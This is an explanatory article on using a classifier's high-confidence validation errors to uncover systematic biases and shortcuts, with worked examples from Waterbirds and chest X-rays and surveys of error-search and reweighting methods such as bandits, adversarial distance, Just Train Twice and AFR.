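# Finding a model's systematic biases from its own high-confidence validation errors

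## What is a high-confidence validation error, and why might it reveal a bias?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as chest X-rays with and without a collapsed lung. Developers build one by giving a model thousands of examples with the right answers, called labels, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. They keep some labelled examples, called the validation set, out of training and use them to check the finished model. A validation error is a wrong answer on one of these examples.

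Developers usually just count a model's validation errors, but they can also compare the errors to find what they share. If a bird classifier fails mostly on seabirds photographed inland, the failures probably have a common cause, and the model has a systematic bias, which is a tendency to go wrong in the same way on inputs that share a property. The property can be a person's sex or skin colour, but in much of the research it is something more ordinary, such as a background or a piece of hospital equipment. Searching for biases this way is self-diagnosis because developers diagnose their own model from its errors, not because they ask the model about itself. In an external audit, people independent of the developer test the model, usually on groups and data that they pick themselves.

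### Confidence, calibration and unknown unknowns

For each input a classifier outputs a probability for every class, and its answer is the class with the highest one. That top probability is the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. In symbols, with Ŷ for the predicted class, Y for the true one and P̂ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

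P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks in use at the time were far from calibrated. A 110-layer image network had an average confidence substantially above its accuracy, while a 5-layer network of an older design was close to calibrated. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some later families of networks are both highly accurate and well calibrated.

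Even a perfectly calibrated model gets one in twenty of its answers wrong when it gives them with 0.95 confidence. Finding a bias depends on which answers those are.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) divides a model's errors by confidence, using terms from earlier work by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost. A known unknown is an error made with low confidence. Low confidence alerts the developer to possible errors, and the developer can pass such cases to a person or collect more labels for similar ones. An unknown unknown, or high-confidence error, is made with confidence above a threshold the developer has chosen, and it comes with no such warning.

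Low-confidence and high-confidence errors tend to have different causes. A blurred photograph, or an animal half hidden behind a sofa, offers weak or mixed evidence, and the probability spreads over several classes. To be wrong at 0.97, a model has to pick up something that counts strongly in favour of the wrong answer. (Or the label is wrong and the model is right, which happens too.)

### How a shortcut makes a model confidently wrong

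Lakkaraju and colleagues use a simple example to illustrate where such misleading evidence comes from. Suppose all the dogs in the training photographs are black and all the cats are white or brown. Nose shape, whiskers and eye shape would all help to distinguish the animals, but colour alone separates the two classes perfectly, so a model may learn to use only colour. Training doesn't correct this, because the colour rule makes no mistakes on the training set. Such a model will label a white dog "cat" with high confidence, because every white animal in the training set was a cat, and it will repeat the error on other white dogs.

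Colour is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not define it. Many papers call this a spurious correlation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes real cases, including networks that recognise cows on grassland but fail on cows at the beach. It also gives a toy example, in which the researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the locations, not the shapes. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than guessing once the researchers moved the shapes around. A test on data like the training data could not have shown which rule the network had learned, because location and shape both give the right answer every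 time.

Developers often make the validation set by splitting off a random part of the training data, so the two sets tend to contain the same correlations. Validation errors can still reveal a shortcut because those correlations are rarely perfect. Even if most cows in the data stand on grass, for example, some may stand on beaches. An example on which the shortcut points to the wrong label is called a bias-conflicting example. If the validation set contains a few of these, a model that depends on the shortcut will tend to fail on them while doing well elsewhere.

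All the cows on beaches form a slice, which *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines as a group of examples "that share an attribute or characteristic". Slice discovery is the automatic search for slices on which a model does worse than elsewhere. Researchers who already know the relevant groups often report worst-group accuracy instead, which is the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

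*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) explains why these failures come with high confidence. Ordinary training pushes a model towards calibration within each shortcut group, so its predictions move towards the rate at which the label occurred in that group. If 95% of the training images with some feature belong to class A, the model in effect learns to start from a probability of about 0.95 for A whenever the feature is present. That starting point is sensible for most images, but on a bias-conflicting image it is likely to lead to a confident mistake unless the other evidence in the image is strong.

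A missing shortcut can also mislead a model. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) reason in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* that when a model wrongly puts an image into a class, the shortcut for that class is probably present, and when it wrongly leaves an image out of a class, the shortcut is probably absent. With two classes, both are often true of the same error. For example, a white dog mistaken for a cat lacks the black coat associated with "dog" and has the white coat associated with "cat".

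Measurements mostly support this pattern. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) used five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, each with a known shortcut, and measured accuracy on only the answers above a confidence threshold as they gradually raised it. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. In the worst group of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is the label and gender the shortcut, accuracy fell because more confident answers were more often wrong. On three of the other datasets, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others, and on the last it rose slowly. High confidence therefore doesn't reliably indicate error within the worst group. A high threshold still tends to raise that group's share of the remaining errors, because it removes errors from the other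 groups faster.

Choosing the model with the best validation accuracy does not prevent shortcut learning, since a shortcut that works on 95% of the data gives high accuracy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes models tuned this way. Where the spurious correlation was strong, they were almost perfect on the groups that fit the shortcut and failed almost completely on those that did not.

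### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

The best-known medical case concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat by putting a drain into the chest. The drain is visible on an X-ray, and a model that detects drains is detecting patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a neural network for a public dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's false positives and false negatives and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The team then labelled the test cases for drains and measured performance separately for cases with and without them. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased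 case above a randomly chosen healthy one; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.87 overall, in line with published results, but 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The share of the model's positive calls that were correct was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without.

In the test set, 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, so the headline figure mostly measured performance on treated patients. These patients are usually out of danger, but an untreated pneumothorax can kill. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification, where a class contains distinct unlabelled subsets and the average hides a failure on one of them.

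The radiologist reviewed errors regardless of confidence, so the case by itself supports error review in general. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) provides the link to confidence. It reports on pneumothorax models trained on the same dataset and on a second one. The models' confidence that a patient had a pneumothorax was consistently higher when a drain was visible, whether or not the patient had the disease. The drains also accounted for a gap in performance between men and women that earlier studies had found but not explained. When Olesen and colleagues equalised the frequency of drains between the sexes in one of the datasets, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The 80% figure deserves some suspicion, because with the drain labels that Olesen and colleagues used, fewer than half of the pneumothorax cases in the original dataset had a drain. They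 themselves cite the disagreement between labelling efforts as a reason for caution.

Newer models still have this problem. Kina and Petersen built a training set in which 75% of pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of healthy cases did not, and fully trained a standard image network on it. Its AUC was 0.995 on test cases that fit the shortcut and 0.226 on cases that contradicted it. The second figure is much worse than guessing, since it means that when a pneumothorax patient was paired with a healthy one, the model gave the healthy patient the higher score roughly three times out of four. They also tested two medical foundation models, which are large networks trained beforehand on broad collections of data, and fitted only a small classifier on top of each. These had AUCs of about 0.9 on cases that fit the shortcut and between 0.57 and 0.64 on the rest. The test set had only 100 images,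 but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

### Waterbirds

Hospital data are messy, and researchers who want to know whether a method finds a shortcut need a dataset where they planted the shortcut themselves. The usual choice is Waterbirds, from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of an existing photograph collection, sorted the species into waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards and so on) and landbirds, and pasted each bird onto a new background of either water or forest. In the training set 95% of the birds of each class got the background that suits them. *SwordBench* (2026) lists the resulting counts:

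| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |

The training column shows that a model could classify 95% of the training images correctly from the background alone, by labeling every bird on land a landbird and every bird on water a waterbird. If such a model were perfectly calibrated on the training set, its confidence would be 0.98 on land (3,498 out of 3,554) and 0.85 on water (1,057 out of 1,241). All its errors would be on bias-conflicting images, and it would be more confident when it mislabeled waterbirds on land than when it mislabeled landbirds on water.

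Real models also use the bird, so they do better than this, but sometimes only slightly. The standard network that Sagawa and colleagues trained reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, weighted to match the training mix, but only 60.0% in the worst group. It made no errors on the training images, even among the 56 waterbirds on land. A large network can memorise a few dozen exceptions, so the search for biases uses examples from outside the training set.

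The usual measures of uncertainty don't expose such a model either. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) had classifiers return a set of possible labels for each image, sized so that the set should contain the right one 90% of the time. In one Waterbirds test, the sets contained the right label for 89% of all images but only 51% of those showing waterbirds on land.

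### A worked example

Sagawa and colleagues balanced land and water backgrounds in their validation and test sets so that the rare groups would be large enough to measure. They note that an ordinary validation set would be as skewed as the training data. This invented example, modeled on Waterbirds, keeps the skew. A developer has 1,000 validation photographs of waterbirds, 950 on water and 50 on land, and a model that misclassifies 49 of the 1,000.

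| | On water | On land | Share on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Errors | 19 | 30 | 61% |
| Errors above 0.9 confidence | 4 | 24 | 86% |

The overall accuracy of 95.1% is not alarming, but the model errs on 2% of the water photographs and 60% of the land ones. If errors were unrelated to the background, about 5% of them would fall on land. That would be one or two of the 28 confident errors, but the actual number is 24. The threshold of 0.9 makes this pattern easier to see because it discards most of the errors on water (15 of 19) and few of those on land (6 of 30), leaving a small set of photographs that nearly all have a land background.

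The natural inference from the table is that the model treats a land background as evidence for "landbird", but other causes could produce the same pattern. For example, the birds on land might be smaller in the frame, or the forest backgrounds might be darker. The inference is still a good hypothesis, which the developer can test, for instance by swapping the backgrounds and seeing whether the model's answers change.

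It also assumes that the labels are correct and that the validation set contains some bias-conflicting examples. Both assumptions hold here because the example is invented. If someone had mislabelled 24 landbirds as waterbirds, a good model would produce the same bottom row. Without the 50 land photographs, the same model would show 98% accuracy and no sign of a problem. Vitry and colleagues warn that shortcuts can stay hidden in this way when the held-out data share the training correlation.

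The 0.9 cut-off is also a weakness, because an overconfident model will push ordinary mistakes above it. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) therefore first recalibrates every classifier on validation data, so that the confident errors it finds are not just a by-product of poor calibration. It uses temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single constant. With two classes, this changes how many errors exceed the threshold but not their ranking by confidence.

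Finally, the errors have to cluster. Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose search algorithm depends on this, assume that errors from biased training data occupy particular regions of the data rather than falling at random, and that the available features are rich enough to characterise those regions. A model with a dozen weak shortcuts, each causing two or three validation errors, could easily violate the assumption in practice, because there would be too few errors of each type for anyone to see a pattern. The table also records the background of every photograph, which developers rarely have. With only the 28 confident errors to go on, a person or an algorithm has to notice the land backgrounds.

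## How can confident errors be found when few labels are available?

In the worked example, the developer has a correct label for each of the 1,000 photographs, but such labels are often unavailable. A company may run a classifier over millions of web pages, or buy one from a supplier that keeps its training data private. It has a prediction and a confidence for every input, but must pay people to find out which predictions are wrong, so it has to choose which inputs they should check.

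Choosing examples to label at random wastes most of the money when errors are rare. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost give the example of a filter that keeps advertisements off pages containing hate speech. Fewer than one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If the filter is right about 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, a person has to read about 20,000 randomly chosen pages to find one hateful page that the filter missed, and will also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it wrongly flagged.

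The usual alternative is uncertainty sampling, which means labelling the inputs the model is least confident about. This finds many errors, and the new labels are useful for retraining. But it avoids confident predictions, so it rarely finds confident errors.

### Paying people to fool the model

Attenberg and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to submit web pages they expected a classifier to get wrong. Trusted judges then decided what each page contained.

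The team tried several payment schemes. At first workers received 1 cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier misclassified, but they had to wait minutes or hours to learn the result. When the team began to show the classifier's answer immediately, workers looked for the easy errors, which were harmless pages flagged as hateful. Some also submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier had misclassified them. The team then set separate tasks for the two kinds of error and made the bonus proportional to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, so only errors at close to 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents.

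For comparison, other people inspected random pages, with equal numbers from each band of confidence. They found errors in 9% of the pages for a hate-speech classifier and 16% for an adult-content classifier. The rates among pages that workers submitted were 27% and just over 25%. These figures slightly overstate the workers' success, because workers could see the classifier's answer before submitting a page, and pages they tried but didn't submit weren't counted. The severity of the errors is a more informative comparison. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had labeled the page harmless with 100% confidence, while the inspections mostly found near misses.

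The errors the workers found also followed a pattern. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model to separate the false positives from the false negatives among them, and it did well on errors it had not seen, which would be unlikely if the errors were unrelated. It did poorly on the errors from the random inspections, so the two methods were finding different problems. Ipeirotis (2011), in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, adds that workers who found a weakness in the classifier, such as pornography in several languages, kept probing it. He also reports that the team could not add the errors to the existing classifier without making it worse.

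This approach needs people who can find new inputs, which is easy enough with web pages but hard with chest X-rays. A developer working with X-rays usually has a fixed pool of unlabelled cases and needs a way to choose which ones to label.

### Searching a pool with a bandit

Lakkaraju and colleagues designed the first algorithm for this choice. It needs only the model's predictions and confidences, some features of the inputs, and an oracle (a person who supplies the true label of any input for a price).

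The user first names a critical class, one where a false positive is costly, and keeps only the inputs that the model assigns to that class with confidence above 0.65. In the example of the white dogs, this pool would be all the photographs that the model confidently calls cats. Each query to the oracle then has a utility:

u(x) = 1[true label of x is not the critical class] − γ × cost(x)

The first term is 1 if x is an error and 0 otherwise. The cost lies between 0 and 1, and γ sets its weight. Lakkaraju and colleagues used γ = 0.2 and gave every photograph a cost of 1, so a query had a utility of 0.8 if it found an error and −0.2 if it didn't. For text, the cost rose with length. The aim is to maximise total utility over a fixed number of queries.

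The algorithm next divides the pool into partitions. A standard pattern-mining program proposes many short conditions, such as "contains this word and lacks that one", each of which covers some of the inputs. Each condition gets a weight, which is low if the inputs it covers have similar features and similar confidences, if they differ from the inputs under other conditions, and if the condition is short. The algorithm looks for the set of conditions that covers the whole pool with the lowest total weight. This is a weighted set-cover problem, which is too hard to solve exactly at scale, so the algorithm repeatedly picks the condition that covers the most uncovered inputs per unit of weight, until every input is covered. The resulting total weight is at most about ln N times the lowest possible, where N is the number of inputs. An input covered by several conditions goes to the partition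 whose centre is closest.

The remaining problem is how to spread the queries over the partitions. Lakkaraju and colleagues treat it as a multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide the coins between machines that have paid well and machines that are almost untried. Each partition is an arm. The algorithm queries one random input from every partition, and after that always picks the partition i with the highest value of

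ū(i) + √(2 log N / N(i))

Here ū(i) is the average utility from partition i so far, N(i) is the number of queries made there and N is the total number of queries. The second term is large for partitions with few queries, which keeps the search from settling on one partition too early. After each answer, the algorithm updates these numbers and picks the next partition.

An ordinary bandit method assumes that an arm's expected reward stays the same, but querying a partition uses up its inputs, and an error found once can't be found again. The algorithm therefore weights each old result by the number of inputs left in the partition now, divided by the number left just after that query. If a partition starts with 40 photographs, 30 are left after the tenth query and 15 after the twenty-fifth, so the tenth result then counts for 15/30, or half. The averages and counts in the formula all use these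 discounted values. A partition's old results lose no weight while the algorithm queries other partitions, whereas standard discounting would reduce their weight over time anyway, at a rate the user has to set.

The tests used four datasets, each with a known cause of confident errors:

| Data | Cause of the errors | Critical class |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sentences giving opinions on films | Groups of negative sentences missing from training | Positive |
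| 10,000 subjective and objective sentences about films | Groups of sentences missing from training | Objective |
| 50,000 Amazon reviews | Training on electronics, testing on books | Positive |
| 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs | Training only on black dogs and on cats that are not black | Cat |

The budget was 20% of the pool. To check the partitions, Lakkaraju and colleagues measured the entropy of the errors across them, which is 0 if one partition holds all the errors and highest if the errors are spread evenly. The entropy was 32–37% lower than when they randomly shuffled the same inputs among partitions of the same sizes. This supports the assumption that such errors cluster, at least when the bias is planted.

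On all four datasets, the full method had lower regret than random choice, two methods that look for inputs unlike the training data, and uncertainty sampling, which here means taking the lowest confidences above 0.65. Regret is the gap between the utility collected and that of an ideal policy. On the photographs, the bandit returned often to partitions of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and mostly avoided the white cats. This was the right behaviour because the only dogs in the model's training data were black.

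A developer can read the conditions that define the partitions. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* uses a similar idea to involve people in the search again. Its method learns readable rules that approximate the model's confident predictions, then shows workers a rule and challenges them to contradict it.

### Finding new errors instead of more of the same

A bandit that finds a partition with many confident errors keeps sampling from it. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, argue that this is a poor way to learn about a model, because the fiftieth misclassified white chihuahua counts as much as the first example of a different failure. Counting errors also ignores how much of a blind spot they cover and whether they occur among common or very rare inputs. In Bansal and Weld's version of the cat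 and dog data, which had no black cats in training, the best bandit policy mostly returned photographs of similar tabby cats near a cage.

Their alternative scores the set of discovered errors as a whole. If S is the set of errors found so far and c(x) is the model's confidence on input x, then

U = Σ c(x) × max sim(x, s)

where the sum runs over every input in the pool and the maximum over the errors s in S. The similarity sim(x, s) falls off quickly with distance. Each input is thus "covered" by its nearest known error, and a new error next to an old one adds almost nothing.

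This utility has diminishing returns, so a greedy search that knew where all the errors were would be guaranteed to come within a constant factor of the best result. In practice, the search has to estimate the chance of an error, starting from the model's confidence and revising the estimate for each cluster of inputs as labels come in. Bansal and Weld report that their search achieves 24% to 46% more coverage than the bandit, and on average 61% of what the greedy search achieves with full knowledge. The gap with the bandit is not surprising, because the bandit was not built to maximise coverage. Their search also beat uncertainty sampling on all four datasets, though that result has not held up well.

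### More errors than the confidence predicts

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, reran the comparison on 1,000 random samples from each of Bansal and Weld's four datasets. Uncertainty sampling achieved more coverage than the coverage-based search on all of them. This can happen because the formula rewards errors near confident predictions, even when the errors themselves are not confident. A search can therefore score well by collecting many easy errors at a confidence of 0.66.

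Their main objection also applies to the bandit. Even a calibrated model is wrong on 35% of its predictions at 0.65 confidence. If a search finds errors at the expected rate, it shows only that the confidence scores are accurate, and picking inputs at random from the same confidence range could have found as many.

Maurer and Bennette therefore divide the number of errors found by the number that the confidences predict:

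standardized discovery ratio = errors found / Σ (1 − confidence)

The sum runs over all the inputs that the oracle labelled. The idea comes from medical statistics, where the standardised mortality ratio compares the deaths in a group of patients with the deaths one would expect from their initial risk. An invented example shows how it can reverse a verdict:

| | Labels bought | Confidence of each | Errors expected | Errors found | Ratio |
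|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search A | 100 | 0.70 | 30 | 30 | 1.0 |
| Search B | 100 | 0.95 | 5 | 15 | 3.0 |

Search A finds twice as many errors, but the developer learns nothing new from them. Search B finds a region where the model is wrong three times as often as its confidence implies, and with 100 labels that is very unlikely to be luck. But with only ten labels at 0.95 confidence, the expected number of errors is 0.5, so a single error gives a ratio of 2, and a calibrated model would make at least one error about 40% of the time.

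A model can rely on a shortcut and still have a ratio of 1. The imaginary Waterbirds classifier, for example, uses only the background and is perfectly calibrated on the training images. For the birds on land, its confidences predict 56 errors and it makes exactly 56, all of them on waterbirds. For those 56 images alone, the confidences predict 0.9 errors, so the ratio is above 60. A search would find this group only if its features could separate waterbirds from landbirds, which the model fails to do. Maurer and Bennette are therefore right that a raw count is weak evidence, but errors that occur at the expected rate can still be informative if they have something in common.

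Maurer and Bennette also propose their own search. Each error adds log(1/(1 − confidence)) to the score, which is about 1.1 at a confidence of 0.66 and 4.6 at 0.99. The score falls if the errors found are far from the rest of the pool. On the cat and dog photographs, the search's median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage-based search and 1.6 times that of both the bandit and uncertainty sampling. On the two sets of film sentences, where the models were most overconfident just above the threshold, all four methods did about equally well.

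### Images that change class too easily

In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti look for a warning sign that needs no labels. Small changes to an image can flip a classifier's prediction, and some images need much less change than others. The researchers guessed that a confident prediction that flips unusually easily depends on a fragile feature and deserves less trust.

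For each image in the pool, the method starts with a heavily altered version that the model puts in a different class. It then moves this version back towards the original in small random steps, rejecting any step that would restore the original prediction. The average difference per pixel that remains measures how much the image can change before the prediction does. The method then fits a smooth curve to these differences to estimate the usual difference at each level of confidence. An image's adversarial distance is its own difference minus the usual one for its confidence, and the oracle labels the images with the lowest values. The method takes a lot of computing because the model has to classify many versions of every image, but it requires no access to the model's internals.

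The team compared adversarial distance with the bandit, the coverage-based search, uncertainty sampling and random choice. They used three neural networks, recalibrated as described earlier, and ran 1,000 trials in which each method could request 50 labels from a pool of 2,000 confident predictions. On cats and dogs, again with no black cats in training, the other methods found about as many errors as expected, a ratio close to 1. Adversarial distance found four times as many as expected after 20 labels and still more than twice as many after 50. This decline suggests that it suits short searches better than long ones. It also had the highest average ratio on the other two datasets, which tested a face classifier trained in colour on black-and-white images and a deliberately overtrained shoe classifier.

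The ranking was different by raw count. Uncertainty sampling and the coverage-based search found the most errors, both by choosing low-confidence predictions. This weakens the original case for the bandit, which had beaten uncertainty sampling on a measure close to a raw count. But the conditions differed, since Lakkaraju and colleagues mainly reported results for decision trees and allowed a much larger share of the pool to be labeled. They had also not released their code, so the later comparisons rely on Bansal and Weld's reimplementation.

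The most relevant result for finding a bias is that most of the errors were dogs with light fur or on a light background. The team used an explanation tool to mark the image regions that most influenced each prediction, and where it marked any, light-coloured patches were the strongest evidence for "cat". That fits the training data, which contained no black cats. But the team already knew about the missing cats, so this is weaker evidence than if someone who didn't know had reached the same conclusion from the photographs. It is also unclear how well the method would work on a shortcut that fills most of the image, such as a forest background, because a small change may not disturb it.

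### Students who were confidently misjudged

Sometimes labels become available without annotation, but late. In *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident*, Galici, Käser and colleagues (2023) studied models that predict from students' online activity whether they will fail a course, so that instructors know whom to help. The data came from three large online courses and three university courses in which students prepared with online videos and quizzes before class. All the outcomes were known, so the study didn't test how to find confident errors with few labels, but it shows what such errors look like in an ordinary application.

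Galici and colleagues counted wrong predictions with a confidence of at least 0.75. On the university courses, a neural network made more of these errors than low-confidence predictions, right or wrong. A random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) had comparable accuracy but was usually unsure. Errors were rarer in the online courses, but they still affected more than 300 students in the largest group affected, or 2% of that group. The study does not compare these counts with the number of errors expected from the models' confidences. The network gave probabilities near 0 or 1 on the university courses despite its modest accuracy there, so recalibration alone might have removed many of its confident errors.

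The team also asked 112 education researchers to imagine a prediction tool that warned them when its prediction about a student might be confidently wrong. About 82% said they would feel better supported in diagnosing students' difficulties, but most would still rely on the tool less than on a colleague's recommendation.

To find out what the misjudged students had in common, Galici and colleagues fitted a regression on 45 measures of behaviour plus gender and geographic origin. Gender and origin mattered little, but in the university courses, how students played, stopped and sped up videos did matter. Students who passed tended to do these things often, and the team conjectures that the models could not distinguish students who were consolidating the material from those who were struggling with it. This is plausible, but the regression treats confident correct predictions, unsure predictions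 and confident errors as points on a scale, coded 0, 1 and 2, so a habit that only makes the model unsure can look like a cause of confident errors.

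## Do a model's errors pick out the examples that contradict its shortcut?

A developer can try to use a model's errors to repair it before working out what is wrong with it. The errors take the place of group labels, which for Waterbirds would record the background of every photograph. Group labels make repair fairly easy. Group DRO, a training method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, uses them to concentrate on whichever group the model currently does worst on. If most of the errors are bias-conflicting examples, giving the errors extra weight in training should have a similar effect.

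### Errors on the training data

The early methods used errors on the training data, not on a validation set. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images of coloured digits, 99% of which had a colour that matched the digit. A network trained to read the digits got 50% right on test images without this correlation, compared with 96% for a network whose training images never had it. But a network trained to name the colours lost almost no accuracy. The correlation did damage only when the misleading feature was easier to learn than the real one. The digit-reading network also first fitted the images that matched the shortcut. Its loss (−log p, where p is the probability it gives to the true class) on bias-conflicting images, where the colour did not match the digit, rose at first and fell only later.

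Learning from Failure exploits this delay by training two networks side by side. The first is biased on purpose. Its loss is (1 − p^q)/q, which multiplies the usual training signal from each example by p^q, so the examples it already gets right have the most influence. The second network gives each example the weight

W = L_B / (L_B + L_D)

where L_B is the ordinary loss of the biased network on that example and L_D is that of the second network. Suppose the second network is still undecided, at p = 0.5. An example on which the biased network has p = 0.05 gets a weight of 0.81, and one on which it has p = 0.99 gets 0.01. With colour matching the digit in 99.5% of the training images, this raised accuracy on uncorrelated test images from 35% to 63%.

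Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, reduced the procedure to two steps. They trained an ordinary model for a limited number of passes over the data and listed the training examples it got wrong. Then they trained a second model on the same data, with each listed example repeated many times. The first model's training has to stop before the model memorises the exceptions, or the list will be empty.

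Just Train Twice tests its method on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words like "never" are a shortcut for contradiction. In CivilComments, a model decides whether an online comment is toxic, and mentions of groups such as Muslims or women are the shortcut. On average, the method closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO, while its average accuracy was about 4 points below that of the best method on each dataset.

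Liu and colleagues also compared the list of errors with the true groups. The rates they report for Waterbirds imply a list of about 257 images, made up roughly as follows:

| Group | Training images | On the error list | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 19% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 27% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 53% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 1% |

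The list caught nearly all of the smallest group, but only about half of the bias-conflicting images overall (118 of 240). More than half of the list was waterbirds on water, which fit the shortcut. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model often missed these because waterbirds are rare, at 23% of the training images. Similarly, blonde women fit the shortcut on CelebA, and the reported rates imply that they made up about three quarters of the list. Blond men, the group with the lowest accuracy, made up 9% of the list, which is still ten times their share of the training data. On MultiNLI, the worst group was only about twice as common among the errors as in the data.

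So the errors include examples that contradict the shortcut, mixed with others that don't. Two further tests on Waterbirds show why such a mixture can still be useful. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the list of errors, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the gain came from correcting the shortage of waterbirds, a separate problem from the backgrounds. When they instead replaced every error with a random image from the same group, whether or not the model had misclassified it, accuracy barely changed, at 86%. The list helped because it had a useful mix of groups, and it hardly mattered which images represented each group.

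Just Train Twice still needs some group labels. Liu and colleagues chose the length of the first training run and the number of repeats by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both worse than ordinary training tuned with group labels. A small labelled set was enough (119 images for Waterbirds), but someone had to know to label the background.

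### Confident errors on held-out data

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, moved the search to held-out data. There, even a fully trained network still fails on bias-conflicting examples, so there is no need to stop its training early. Their method, AFR for short, trains a network on 80% of the training set and keeps the other 20% for the repair. Each held-out example gets a weight proportional to

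β × exp(−γp)

where p is again the probability the network gives to the true class. The constant γ controls how strongly the weights favour badly predicted examples, and β is one divided by the number of held-out examples in the same class, which gives rare classes more weight.

With γ = 4, an example whose true class gets probability p = 0.05 weighs about 37 times as much as one of the same class at p = 0.95, since exp(4 × 0.9) ≈ 37. An example at p = 0.5 weighs only about 6 times as much. With two classes, p = 0.05 means the network predicted the wrong class with 0.95 confidence. AFR therefore gives the most weight to high-confidence errors, but it has no threshold, so every example gets some weight.

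AFR then retrains only the last layer. The earlier layers of a network turn each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the last layer computes the class scores from that list. An ordinary network's embedding usually contains both the real features and the shortcut, so changing how much the last layer relies on each is often enough. This retraining usually takes less than a minute.

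On Waterbirds, setting γ to 4.4 gave each of the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight, even though waterbirds on land are about 1% of the training data. Worst-group accuracy reached 90.4%. Qiu and colleagues also tried a pneumonia dataset that combined X-rays from two sources, where the source was the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy rose from 4.4% to 56.0%, but average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 70.1%, which is a serious drawback if most patients belong to the groups the original model handled well.

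Class balancing alone accounts for some of the improvement on Waterbirds. With γ = 0, the weights don't depend on p and only balance the classes, and worst-group accuracy still rose significantly. Qiu and colleagues also used group labels to tune γ, though on Waterbirds five labelled images were nearly enough for this.

On CelebA, the network does worst on blond men and second worst on blonde women, but there are 14 times as many blonde women, so any weight large enough to help the men gives the women far too much influence. Qiu and colleagues trained a separate network to find the best weights from the label and the model's predictions, but it could not balance the groups either. When they used the true groups to set the weights, the same retraining reached 86%, against 82% for AFR. The predictions don't contain enough information to separate a misjudged blond man from a misjudged blonde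 woman.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining the last layer helped when the held-out data had a better balance of groups than the training data, but not when the balance was the same. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that retraining helps because the embeddings of each class collapse to a single point on training data but stay spread out on held-out data. They conclude that AFR works mainly by balancing the groups without using group labels, which agrees with the swap test in *Just Train Twice*.

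### Tuning without group labels

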